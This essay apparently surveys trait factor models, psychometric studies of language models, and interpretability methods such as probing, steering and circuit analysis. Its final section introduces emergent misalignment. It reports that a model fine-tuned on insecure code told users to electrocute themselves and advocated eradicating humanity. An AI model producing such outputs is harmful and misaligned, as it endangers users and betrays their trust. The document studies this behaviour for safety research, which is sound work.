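In the random version of Thomson's model, the factor is the sum of all $N$ of a person's components. Test A shares $Np$ components with this total, so its loading, which is its correlation with the total, is $Np/\sqrt{Np\cdot N}=\sqrt p$. The total also accounts for the whole correlation between A and B, because $\sqrt{pq}-\sqrt p\sqrt q=0$. It therefore meets all the statistical requirements for *g*, apart from small deviations due to the random draw of components.

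Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of Gs*, concludes from similar algebra that Thomson merely restated Spearman's theory. Every component can contribute to any test, so each one is already a small piece of general ability, and the fraction of components that a test uses is equivalent to its loading. Tredoux also rejects Thomson's later claim that chance alone produces the pattern, since the mind must also be assumed to contain components useful for every sort of problem. Thomson's model also does not explain how a mind would recruit the right fraction of its components for a given problem.

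Tredoux is right about the algebra, but the two theories predict different results if someone changes a component. With $p=0.5$ for every test, removing one of the 1,000 components leaves about half of the tests untouched and barely affects the others. Reducing a true common cause would lower scores on every test in proportion to the test's loading. Two people with the same total may also have quite different strengths, as can two people with the same sum of limits in the mutualism model.

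Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived the theory in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, using Thomson's word "bonds" for the components. *Measuring mental capacity*, a later paper on how to fit the model, calls it statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's but says the two give radically different accounts of how the brain works. The simplest version matches a single factor too closely, since real intelligence tests fail the statistical test for one factor that the simulated scores easily passed, as *g, a Statistical Myth* points out. Separate pools of components would produce several factors, which could correct this mismatch.

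It may be possible to distinguish the theories without relying on correlations. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) tentatively suggests looking at the scores people would get without random error. If one factor determines these scores on 11 tests, they all lie on a single line in an 11-dimensional space, whereas thousands of components can put them anywhere. Random error hides the line when each person takes a test once. A language model can answer the same question hundreds of times in separate conversations, and averaging the answers would remove most of the error. The result would still need careful interpretation, because a stable peculiarity in one question would also move the scores off the line.

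The idea of shared components fits language models quite naturally. The Carnegie Mellon University notes describe answering a test question as a complicated process that draws on many small skills, with partial overlap between the skills used for different questions. We can't tell from a language model's answers whether the machinery they share consists of many small pieces, as in Thomson's model, or of one piece that matters for all of them.

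### Fifty models and 45 questionnaires

This applies well to a May 2026 study by Plisiecki and colleagues. They sent each question to the 50 models in a separate request, under three sets of instructions. In the neutral version they didn't specify who was answering, in another they asked for a typical human's answers, and in the third they told the model to answer as itself, using whatever in it is functionally similar to human experience.

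For each of the 45 questionnaires, they reduced a model's neutral answers to one score, based on the strongest factor in that questionnaire. They then looked for principal components, which are weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component captured 47.1 percent, the second 12.0 percent and the third 6.8 percent. If the 45 scores had been unrelated, the first component would have captured about 8 percent by chance in a sample of 50 models, so the scores share far more variation than chance would produce. This shared variation spans very different subjects. The strength of the correlation with the first component was 0.95 for a questionnaire on empathy, 0.93 for one on difficulty in regulating emotions, and 0.91 for one on the need for definite answers.

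Plisiecki and colleagues call the component the Pinocchio dimension. They interpret it partly as experiential self-attribution, meaning how readily a model agrees that it has feelings, bodily sensations and other experiences. Their analysis of the wording gives only weak support for this interpretation. Questions about dizziness, trembling or grief tended to correlate more positively with the component, but the wording explained only 7 percent of the differences between questions.

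Changing the instructions provides better evidence. A model answering as a typical human would can report dizziness without claiming to feel dizzy itself. If models differ mainly in their willingness to make such claims, they should disagree less under this instruction, especially on questions about experience. The researchers gave each model a new score that put more weight on questions where disagreement shrank more. This score correlated with the first component at 0.86. They acknowledge that asking about a typical human may also reduce disagreement by encouraging conventional answers.

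Three psychology interns who did not know the hypothesis then rated 300 questions on six properties, and 289 of the questions were usable. In a regression that included all six properties, questions about inner life correlated more positively with the component (standardised coefficient 0.23), and questions where agreement would make a good impression correlated more negatively (−0.41). Models at the high end of the component therefore tend to agree with statements about inner experience and disagree with flattering ones, and the second tendency is at least as important as the first.

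The six ratings together explained 22.1 percent of the variance in how strongly the questions correlated with the component. This figure describes differences between questions, so it doesn't mean that self-attributed experience and social desirability explain 22.1 percent of the differences between models. Most of the variation between questions remains unexplained, though some of it is presumably noise.

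The results also do not show why each model scored as it did. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score, −10.3, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that companies may train their models to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human. They add that such large differences between models from the same company make it doubtful that anyone is aiming for a particular position on this dimension.

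If training is the explanation, it might create one internal variable that controls all claims to experience, or it might adjust hundreds of separate responses that fall under the same guideline. In the second case, the answers' common cause would be a company policy rather than a concept in the model.

### Separating a trait from a habit of answering

A model could also get similar scores on many questionnaires because it tends to pick high numbers, whatever the question. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, by Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, tests for this with questions worded in opposite directions. Someone high in neuroticism should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", while someone who prefers high numbers will agree with both.

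Suppose answers run from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3. Let $\theta$ be the level of the trait and $b$ the response bias, which is positive for a preference for high numbers. Apart from random error, the average answer to questions that point towards the trait is $F=\theta+b$, and the average answer to questions that point away from it is $R=6-\theta+b$. Solving for the two unknowns gives

$$\theta=3+\frac{F-R}{2},\qquad b=\frac{F+R}{2}-3.$$

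A person who averages 4 on the worry questions and 2 on the calm ones has a trait level of 4 and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait level of 3, the middle of the scale, and a bias of 1. A researcher would call this model neurotic if they used only the worry questions, or unusually stable if they used only the calm ones.

The same equations give a test for a whole group: the covariance of $F$ and $R$ is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, because differences in bias move $F$ and $R$ in the same direction and differences in the trait move them in opposite directions. Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-question personality inventory to 56 models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. They also used 24 measures of risk preference, including choices between lotteries, where a model may choose whichever option is labeled "B".

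| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between $F$ and $R$, across five traits | 0.61 to 0.81 | −0.82 to −0.69 |
| Share of the variation due to bias | 81 to 90% | 9 to 16% |
| Correlation between a measure's share of reversed questions and its internal consistency | −0.95 | −0.41 |

The last row concerns internal consistency, which is high when the answers to different questions correlate. Researchers often use it to argue that a questionnaire measures one thing. The models' answers correlated at 0.61 on average in questionnaires with few or no reversed questions, but at nearly zero in balanced ones. This drop follows from the formulas, because scoring a reversed question flips its answer, and a shared bias then makes it correlate negatively with an ordinary question. In a balanced questionnaire, these negative correlations roughly cancel the positive ones, so only the trait can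 keep the average above zero.

The pattern held in several checks. Five models answered all 300 questions with the same number, but leaving those models out only reduced the correlations between $F$ and $R$ to between 0.55 and 0.74. The relation between reversed questions and consistency appeared under all ten ways of questioning the models, including some that kept earlier questions visible, so it does not depend on whether one answer can influence the next.

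These results are strong evidence against inferring a human trait from a high score or high internal consistency. They are weaker evidence against a common cause. A preference for high numbers affects all the answers, so in a questionnaire without reversed questions it is a single factor, although it has nothing to do with worry. Even this factor may not be very general, because the size and direction of a model's bias were most stable within one inventory and less stable between questionnaires and behavioural tasks.

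Meyer and colleagues could not say where the bias comes from. Some models leaned towards high answers and others towards low ones, whereas training models to agree with users would presumably make them all lean towards yes. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the 46 open ones, and on two of the five traits their typical bias was no larger than a person's, but ten models are too few to establish much about the most capable systems. The researchers also warn against concluding that models have no dispositions, since many of the questions, such as whether one likes going to parties, assume a human life.

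Social desirability is separate from this response bias. A model trained to give flattering answers would deny worrying and claim to keep cool, which the formulas count as low neuroticism. Its effect therefore falls within the 10 to 19 percent of the variation that Meyer and colleagues attribute to the trait. This is somewhat at odds with the large role that Plisiecki and colleagues found for social desirability, although the two studies used different models and mostly different questionnaires. A preference for high numbers can't fully explain the Pinocchio dimension. It would make every question correlate with the component in the same direction, but questions about emotional overwhelm correlated positively and questions about loneliness negatively.

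### Differences between models and changes within one

Both studies compare models with one another, so their factors describe differences between models. The claim that a hidden concept drives a model's outputs is about what happens inside each model. A factor that describes differences between models may not correspond to anything inside any one of them.

Suppose three models answer questions about caution and curiosity. The first averages 2 on both, the second 3, and the third 4. Across the models, the two averages correlate perfectly, and one factor explains all their variation. Now suppose any rewording of the prompts that raises a model's caution score by half a point lowers its curiosity score by the same amount. Within each model, the correlation is −1. A single variable that raised both scores would describe how the models differ, but no such variable would be operating when any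 one model responds to a prompt.

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and factor analysis of their scores finds one dominant factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that this factor is largely a stand-in for size, meaning the number of parameters. When Kearns added size to the statistical model as an influence on several capabilities, the dominant factor disappeared and the fit improved after accounting for the statistical model's complexity. Size does cause differences between language models, since building a larger one generally raises many scores at once. But a given model has the same number of parameters whether it is solving an equation or summarising a novel, so size can't explain why it does better on one occasion than on another.

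Sometimes the factor doesn't cause the differences. *g, a Statistical Myth* gives the example of cars, whose weight, length, engine size and price all correlate. Factor analysis returns a leading factor that amounts to the car's size. This factor is a useful summary, but it isn't a part of the car that a mechanic could adjust.

A variable can also exist inside every model without causing differences between them. For example, each model might have a variable that makes its tone more or less anxious depending on the conversation. If this variable had the same default level in all of them, their default answers would not differ in anxiety. The small share of trait variation that Meyer and colleagues found is therefore compatible with strong trait variables inside individual models. They treated each model as one respondent in its default state, and left open what should count as an individual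 when one model can play many characters.

Human personality tests depend on this kind of comparison by design. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, point out that psychologists define personality through differences between people, and choose and score the questions using a human sample. A score keeps its meaning in a new population only if the test has measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers in both populations. If a question loads strongly on extraversion among people and hardly at all among models, the same total score doesn't indicate the same thing in both groups.

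Similar average scores don't show that this condition holds. In one human sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, average trait scores were between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that answers 5 to every question in a balanced questionnaire scores exactly 3 on every trait, which is within that range, because half of its answers count as 5 and the other half as 1.

To study variation within a model, researchers have to keep the model fixed and vary something else. Hsu and colleagues did this by giving the same model the answers of 272 different students. Size and company policy can't explain the variation that remains, since neither changes from one student to the next. Thomson's explanation still can, because different prompts can activate different combinations of components, and answers that share many components will still rise and fall together.

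### Three meanings of "the model has this trait"

Whether these results count against a trait depends on what the claim means. It could mean that something inside the model causes the relevant behaviours, that the behaviours have a certain average, or that the scores relate to other scores as a theory of the trait predicts.

| Meaning | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Cause | Changing the supposed cause leaves the behaviours as they were |
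| Summary | A fresh sample of similar questions gives a different average |
| Place in a web of relations | The scores don't correlate with other measures as the theory predicts |

Psychologists have argued over related questions about construct validity, or whether a test measures what it claims to measure. Freiesleben compares three accounts. On Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid only if the thing it claims to measure exists and variations in that thing cause variations in the scores. Messick and Kane ask whether the evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from a score and the uses they make of it. In 1955, Cronbach and Meehl held that a concept gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of expected relations to other concepts and to observations. The links in this web are relations in a theory and don't have to be influences, so it is not a network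 model in the earlier sense.

Freiesleben favours the web for language models. In the leading theory of human abilities, for example, reasoning should correlate with working memory, and researchers also expect it to be roughly independent of emotional intelligence. A benchmark for reasoning should show both patterns across models. If it doesn't, either the benchmark is bad or the theory needs to change, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first. The questionnaires do poorly by this standard. When scores for empathy, emotional control and the need for definite answers nearly all follow one component, it is hard to argue that each questionnaire measures the trait it is named after.

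A summary can be useful without any of this. Someone who wants to know how often a model will express worry in a certain kind of conversation can sample such conversations and count. The sample may cover only a narrow range of cases, though, since the two questionnaire studies show that reversing the direction of the questions or naming a different respondent can change the result.

Only the causal meaning supports the engineer's hope of changing many behaviours by changing one thing. Borsboom's objection to the web was that correlations are never enough, however large. Freiesleben accepts that a good match with the predicted correlations doesn't establish a cause, but regards the causal account as too demanding for language models at present. It would need evidence that a structure inside the model produces all the behaviour the concept covers. According to Freiesleben, the mechanisms researchers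 have located so far mostly concern narrower things, such as the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition.

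## What changing a model's activations can show

Borsboom's causal account requires that a trait exist and that it produce the scores. This is very hard to test in people, but a researcher with a copy of a language model can record every activation, overwrite any of them and run the same prompt again. Being able to do this is the best reply to the warning about hidden causes. Intervening can distinguish Pólya's urn from a bent coin, which is impossible from watching the draws alone. Researchers can likewise look for a language model's hidden variables and change them, so these variables need not stay hypothetical.

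How much such an experiment proves depends on what it finds. Four findings are easy to confuse:

| Finding | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The concept can be decoded | A formula predicts it from the activations |
| Adding its direction changes behaviour | Steering makes the behaviour more common |
| Removing it stops the behaviour | The behaviour disappears after ablation |
| It is one variable | The behaviours share a single source inside the model |

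None of the first three implies the fourth, and decoding and steering don't imply each other.

### Reading a concept and using it

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe can tell angry text from calm text if the activations record that the word "furious" occurred, even if the model doesn't use that record. An older test checks whether the model uses the information by removing the decoded direction and measuring the change in performance. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) traces this test to Elazar and colleagues.

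People take different risks after a loss on paper than after a final loss. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports that a probe could distinguish the two situations using a direction in the activations of Gemma, a language model from Google, even in prompts unlike those used to find the direction. But steering the model by pushing its activations along that direction did not reliably change its choices between risky and safe options.

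In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in a model instructed either to be truthful or to deceive. They split the activations into many smaller features and changed some of them. Changing the features closest to the probe's direction flipped the model's behaviour 6.1 percent of the time. When they also took into account how active each feature was, the figure rose to 17.6 percent. The probe contained some useful information about what caused the behaviour, but its direction alone was a poor guide.

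The reverse also happens. A function vector is a direction that makes a model perform a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports vectors that steered models with over 90 percent accuracy but gave incoherent results when translated into words.

Even when both methods work, they can produce different directions. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compared directions for recognising which values a text emphasises with directions for changing that emphasis. It used the cosine, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors and 1 for vectors that point the same way. All twelve cosines were between 0.01 and 0.09, no higher than chance. This doesn't show that the model has two concepts for each value, because different directions for recognising and changing a value can relate to the same concept.

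### Many causes with one bottleneck

Removal seems to provide stronger evidence that one concept lies behind a set of behaviours, but it isn't conclusive. Separate causes can act through a single component, so ablating that component could stop all the behaviours even if they don't share a concept.

Suppose a model is rude for three unrelated reasons. It copies the tone of rude users, it imitates internet forums when a text looks like one, and it becomes curt when someone repeats a question. Each habit adds 1 to the same number in a middle layer, and the later layers choose rude words whenever that number is at least 1. A researcher could make several changes:

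| Change | Rude user | Forum text | Repeated question | Ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rude | Rude | Rude | Polite |
| Set the number to 0 | Polite | Polite | Polite | Polite |
| Add 1 to the number | Rude | Rude | Rude | Rude |
| Switch off tone-copying | Polite | Rude | Rude | Polite |

A probe can read the number. Adding to it causes rudeness, and removing it stops all rudeness. Only the last row shows that no single concept, such as hostility, lies behind the three habits.

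The number is still a common cause of the rude words, and an engineer could monitor it or hold it at 0. But it affects only tone, so it would be a mistake to expect it to also cause dangerous advice, as a hostile persona might. Retraining the model not to copy rude users would leave the other two habits unchanged. The same caution applies to a direction whose removal reduces emergent misalignment.

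The search method can make a bottleneck look even more like a single concept. Suppose a rude user repeats a question on a forum, so the number is 3. Switching off any one habit lowers it to 2, and the answer stays rude. Researchers who disable components one at a time will therefore find only the shared number. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that when several causes are each sufficient, disrupting components reveals only their common output. To find the causes, researchers have to start from a case without the behaviour and restore the components one by one.

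A component can also be necessary without carrying any information about the concept. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons (single numbers within a layer) to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent. Zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The drop alone does not show that the selected neurons store facts about capitals.

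Yavuz then gave the 12 neurons the values they had taken on other questions, and the model's preference hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question: a typical value was 2.53, and a typical deviation from a neuron's own average was 0.12. The model needed this nearly constant signal, but its preference depended little on how the signal varied between questions. Swapping in values from other questions revealed this, which comparison with random neurons could not do.

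### One variable or several

A more direct test of whether behaviours share one source is to try to change one of them alone. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) tried this with three behaviours of Qwen3-30B: agreeing with a user who is wrong, praising a user excessively, and agreeing with a user who is right. Steering along the direction for one behaviour changed that behaviour and had little effect on the other two. If a single mechanism produced all three, steering along any of the directions should have changed them all, so the result is good evidence against a single sycophancy variable in that model.

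Steering along several directions at once is less informative. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) steered along six directions together, including one for perceived risk and one for awareness of being evaluated. In a model with 30 billion parameters, five of the six scores rose together. The paper presents this as evidence for separate features, but strongly steering one shared feature could also raise several scores. The important comparison is between the joint effect and the effect of each direction alone.

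The number of directions a model uses can also differ from the number of variables they encode. The position of a clock hand is one quantity, but encoding it so that 11:59 and 12:01 come out close together takes two numbers. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that video models spread an object's direction of motion over many tens of directions in their activations. Changing one of these activation directions left an error of more than 80 degrees from the intended motion, while changing all of them together reduced the error to less than half a degree. Researchers first tied a language model's refusal of harmful requests to a single direction, but *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports several independent ones.

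### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

Several explanations of the same network can pass strict causal tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough that they could list its possible explanations. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and it learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

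Méloux and colleagues tried both of the main strategies in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithms neural networks have learned. One strategy first looks for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers without the rest, and then interprets each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each.

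One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count every value above 0.25 as "on", and AND if we count only values above 0.75. Both readings can be valid as long as the later gates fit them.

The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR, for example, can be computed as "at least one input but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". To test for an algorithm, a researcher runs the network on one input and copies the activations that supposedly hold an intermediate result into a run on another input. The output should then change as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms this way, and both passed perfectly. In total, they found 159 ways to match the algorithms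 to parts of the network.

They then repeated the experiment with other networks and logic gates. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer explanations, although this effect levelled off after four functions. A language model does many things with the same parameters, which may also reduce the number of possible explanations.

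According to Méloux and colleagues, several mechanistic explanations may be equally useful for predicting or controlling a network. For finding the only correct one, they suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, or combining several kinds of test. Choosing the simplest circuit did not single one out. They accept that their networks are very different from language models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why.

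Some of these explanations are compatible, because a network may do the same thing twice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two components, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit containing only A, only B, or both gives the right output for every input. Preferring smaller circuits doesn't decide between A and B, because they are interchangeable.

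We can rule out the circuit containing only B by forcing A to be 1 while the input is 0. The output becomes 1, but that circuit predicts 0. Forcing B in the same way rules out the circuit containing only A. The correct description includes both, and the ambiguity arose because the earlier tests were too limited. Experiments like these can't resolve all the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found, because their two algorithms had already passed tests that altered the activations.

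Language models show similar redundancy. Yavuz also used questions that take two steps. To reach the answer "Scar" in one of them, the model must first work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step alone. Across three models, the answer then began with the intermediate name for 26 of 32 questions, whereas copying 12 random neurons never made the models prefer that name. Copying the full group made the models prefer the intermediate name to the right answer for 28 questions. For 17 of these, two non-overlapping parts of the group could each do so alone, so the group is not an indivisible unit. Part of the effect was disruption, since copying activations from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer.

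Researchers' choices also add variation. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched GPT-2 small for the circuit that decides which of two people named in a sentence received something. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings, all from published implementations, and 7,561 produced a usable circuit. Mahale then turned each usable circuit into a standard statement about its size and location. Pairs of these statements disagreed 73.2 percent of the time. Of the two most common statements, one placed the behaviour in early layers and the other in late layers. Circuits of equal size still agreed more than random ones would, so they contained some information.

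*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that different circuits might still carry out the same computation. Mahale tested this by comparing how the circuits functioned, and found that they agreed hardly more than by chance. This result comes from one old model and one task, but it is a good reason to repeat a search with other reasonable settings before calling what it finds *the* circuit.

### Do steering vectors have rivals?

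Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering can't reveal a unique direction for a concept. They treat the later layers of a model as approximately linear for small changes. If we add $\alpha$ times a vector $v$ to the activations, the logits (the scores that determine the next token's probabilities) change by about

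$$\alpha Jv,$$

where the table $J$ records how strongly each number in the activation affects each logit. Now suppose there is a vector $v_0$ that has no effect, so that $Jv_0=0$. The set of all such vectors is the null space of $J$. Since $J(v+v_0)=Jv$, the vectors $v$ and $v+v_0$ steer the model identically. We can also multiply $v_0$ by any number, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

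They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a steering vector from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then added random vectors perpendicular to it and scored the models' text with automatic classifiers. They compared scores using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. Values below 0.2 are conventionally considered negligible.

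The average $d$ was between 0.06 and 0.19 with ten random vectors per trait, and between 0.08 and 0.29 with fifty. It reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness when the kind of prompt varied. The paper attributes these higher values to greater variance in the classifiers' scores, although a wider spread would normally make $d$ smaller.

Adding different vectors to a model's activations can have the same effect on its output, but vectors that differ only in a component that doesn't affect the output aren't rival explanations. Suppose a model has three activations and its output depends only on the first two. Adding (1, 0, 0) or (1, 0, 5) then has exactly the same effect, although the cosine between these vectors is only 0.20. Both change the output by raising the first activation by 1, so they describe the same cause. The choice of vector does matter for monitoring the model, because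 a reading along (1, 0, 5) depends mostly on the third activation, which has no effect on the output.

It is also unclear whether such idle directions make up much of a real model. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86 to 94 percent of the activation space is idle, but they base this on how activations vary across 200 prompts, not on which directions have no effect on later layers. If each prompt supplies one activation, 200 prompts can cover at most 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so at least 95 percent of the space would appear idle regardless of its effect on later layers. The researchers acknowledge that they did not directly check whether the two sets of directions match.

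The main experiment may also have been too weak to detect a difference. Every random vector had length 1, and the paper doesn't report how long the steering vectors were. If a steering vector has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by less than six degrees. Such a small change would have little effect even if the added direction were important.

An appendix reports a fairer test, in which the perpendicular vector was as long as the steering vector. Adding it changed the logits 54 to 105 percent as much as steering had, so these vectors clearly affected the model's outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that the vectors' effects are scattered and don't push the trait in a consistent direction. They may be right, but that would keep only the trait scores the same, and the null-space argument requires identical outputs.

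They also point out that adding a perpendicular vector changed the logits less than replacing the steering vector with a random one did. The ratio of the two changes was between 0.47 and 0.73, but a ratio below 1 would be expected from geometry alone. Adding a perpendicular vector moves the activation by one vector length, while replacing one vector with a perpendicular one moves it by $\sqrt2$ lengths. If all directions affected the logits equally, the ratio would be 0.71, and in Qwen it was between 0.67 and 0.73. The ratios were lower in Llama because the steering vector itself moved the logits more than a perpendicular vector did, which suggests its direction was special.

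A second way of finding steering vectors uses the direction of greatest variation in the activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two methods gave vectors with a cosine of −0.54, so they pointed in partly opposite directions. Surprisingly, the resulting scores differed by a $d$ of only 0.19.

Weak steering would explain this. Suppose that the first vector raises sentiment by an amount $e$ and that perpendicular vectors have no effect on it, as the main experiment is meant to show. A second vector of the same length should then lower sentiment by $0.54e$, so the scores should differ by $1.54e$. If that difference is 0.19, $e$ is only 0.12. If the second vector is shorter, $e$ can be larger, but it can't exceed 0.19. So either steering had a negligible effect by the paper's own standard, or perpendicular vectors did affect sentiment. The tables of trait scores can't show which, because they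 compare steered outputs only with each other.

Steering often has weak effects. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a study of 36 models in which the effects varied widely, and another in which prompting worked better than every steering method tested. But the choice of direction can matter a lot. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, and measured steering strength relative to the usual size of the activations. The directions computed for the behaviours worked substantially better than random directions of the same length, directions computed from shuffled labels, and directions that disturbed other outputs equally. The effects also held up on new questions, and the order of their sizes was almost the same as before (rank correlation 0.945).

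Raj's controls are strong evidence that these directions are related to the behaviours, but they don't rule out that other directions would also work. The cosine between two behaviours' directions only modestly predicted how much steering one behaviour would change the other.

### Null models and stated targets

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper recommends checking interpretability methods by applying them to a system that can't contain the mechanism they are meant to detect.

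One such null model is a copy of the network with random parameters. A researcher applies the same method to $B$ random copies and counts how many score at least as well as the trained network. If there are $k$ of them, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+k}{1+B}.$$

If the trained network beats all of 20 random copies, then $p=1/21$, or about 0.048.

The paper applies this test to BERT, an early language model, using 100 random copies. Probes on every layer of the trained network distinguished positive from negative film reviews better than chance. None did significantly better than probes on the random copies, because the words alone provide much of the information and some of it survives random processing. In another model, Pythia-160m, the final layers encoded the locations of places significantly better than layers with random parameters, but the word representations already contained much of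 this information before any layer had processed them.

Null models protect against false discoveries, but they can't distinguish between explanations that all beat chance. The paper therefore recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation must answer, which explanations they will consider and how they will measure errors. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report all of them as an equivalence class. In the example with two copies of the input, the correct report after the first tests is that either copy is sufficient. Asking more questions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it.

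The paper argues that researchers who would object that a network implements one particular algorithm, regardless of what the available tests can establish, also need evidence that singles out that algorithm.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes similar recommendations in the language of causal inference. It says researchers should state their estimand (the exact quantity they want to know), the interventions that could measure it, and the equivalence class of explanations that would remain. A probe measures an association, while steering measures the average effect of changing the activations. Neither establishes what would have happened on a particular occasion if the activations had been different.

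One paper gives the example of a steering vector that reliably makes a model more polite. The vector gives researchers a way to control politeness, but claiming that the model has a politeness variable goes further. To support that claim, the paper recommends testing whether the vector works in other kinds of text, leaves other concepts unchanged and combines predictably with other changes. It also reviews 186 claims from 50 papers and finds that the wording of about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. It attributes this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable results.

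How small the equivalence class must be depends on the purpose. According to Joshi and colleagues, steering may require identifying only the right group of dimensions, whereas editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying individual components. In the example of the rude model, someone who has shown only that setting one number to 0 stops the rudeness should report that it could come from a single source or from several habits that share a bottleneck. That may be enough for an engineer who only wants polite answers. To predict what retraining will do, the engineer also has to switch off the habits one at a time, using conversations in which only one of them is active.

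## Emergent misalignment: one persona or several local changes

Emergent misalignment is the best case for comparing the two explanations, because researchers have argued for both using evidence from interventions as well as correlations. Some think fine-tuning strengthens one harmful persona. Others think it makes many local changes, which have the most effect on the prompts most similar to the training data.

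### The original finding

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The answers didn't mention the security flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it told users to electrocute themselves and advocated eradicating humanity.

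The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6 percent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. In most of this research, another language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and about 50 or higher for coherence, which excludes garbled text.

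As a control, Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on nearly the same vulnerable code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the apparent intent behind the code seems to matter.

### What each explanation predicts

On the persona account, the model uses the training examples as evidence about their author. Someone who quietly inserts security holes is probably malicious in other ways, but the educational framing removes this evidence because it gives an innocent reason for the code. Inferring a rude writer from a rude sentence works the same way, except that here fine-tuning makes the conclusion permanent.

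In its simplest form, this account makes a strict prediction. Let $m_A(x)$ be the increase in harmful answers to prompt $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $A$. If a single persona is responsible, then

$$m_A(x)=P_A\,g(x),$$

where $P_A$ is how much the dataset strengthens the persona and $g(x)$ is how readily the prompt brings it out. Suppose bad financial advice adds 30 percentage points of harmful answers on a question about money and 10 on a question about boredom. If insecure code adds 15 points on the money question, it should add 5 on the boredom question. This is the tetrad rule again, with datasets and prompts in place of tests. It can only hold approximately, since rates can't exceed 100 percent.

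On the local account, fine-tuning changes a model's answer to a prompt to the extent that the model processes the prompt like the training examples. The changes can occur together even if no single component is involved in all of them, as with Thomson's overlapping components. Training on insecure code might then affect one set of prompts most and training on financial advice another, so the relative sizes of the changes need not be the same for both.

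A looser persona account lets $g$ depend on the dataset as well as the prompt, so that the persona is strongest in contexts like those where the model learned it. Because this version can fit any pattern of rates across prompts, it no longer predicts a particular one.

The local account is also incomplete, because it needs something to connect insecure code with praise for dictators. Similarity between prompts can explain where the change appears, but not why training on insecure code produces that praise instead of, say, careless mistakes.

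### A toxic persona among several

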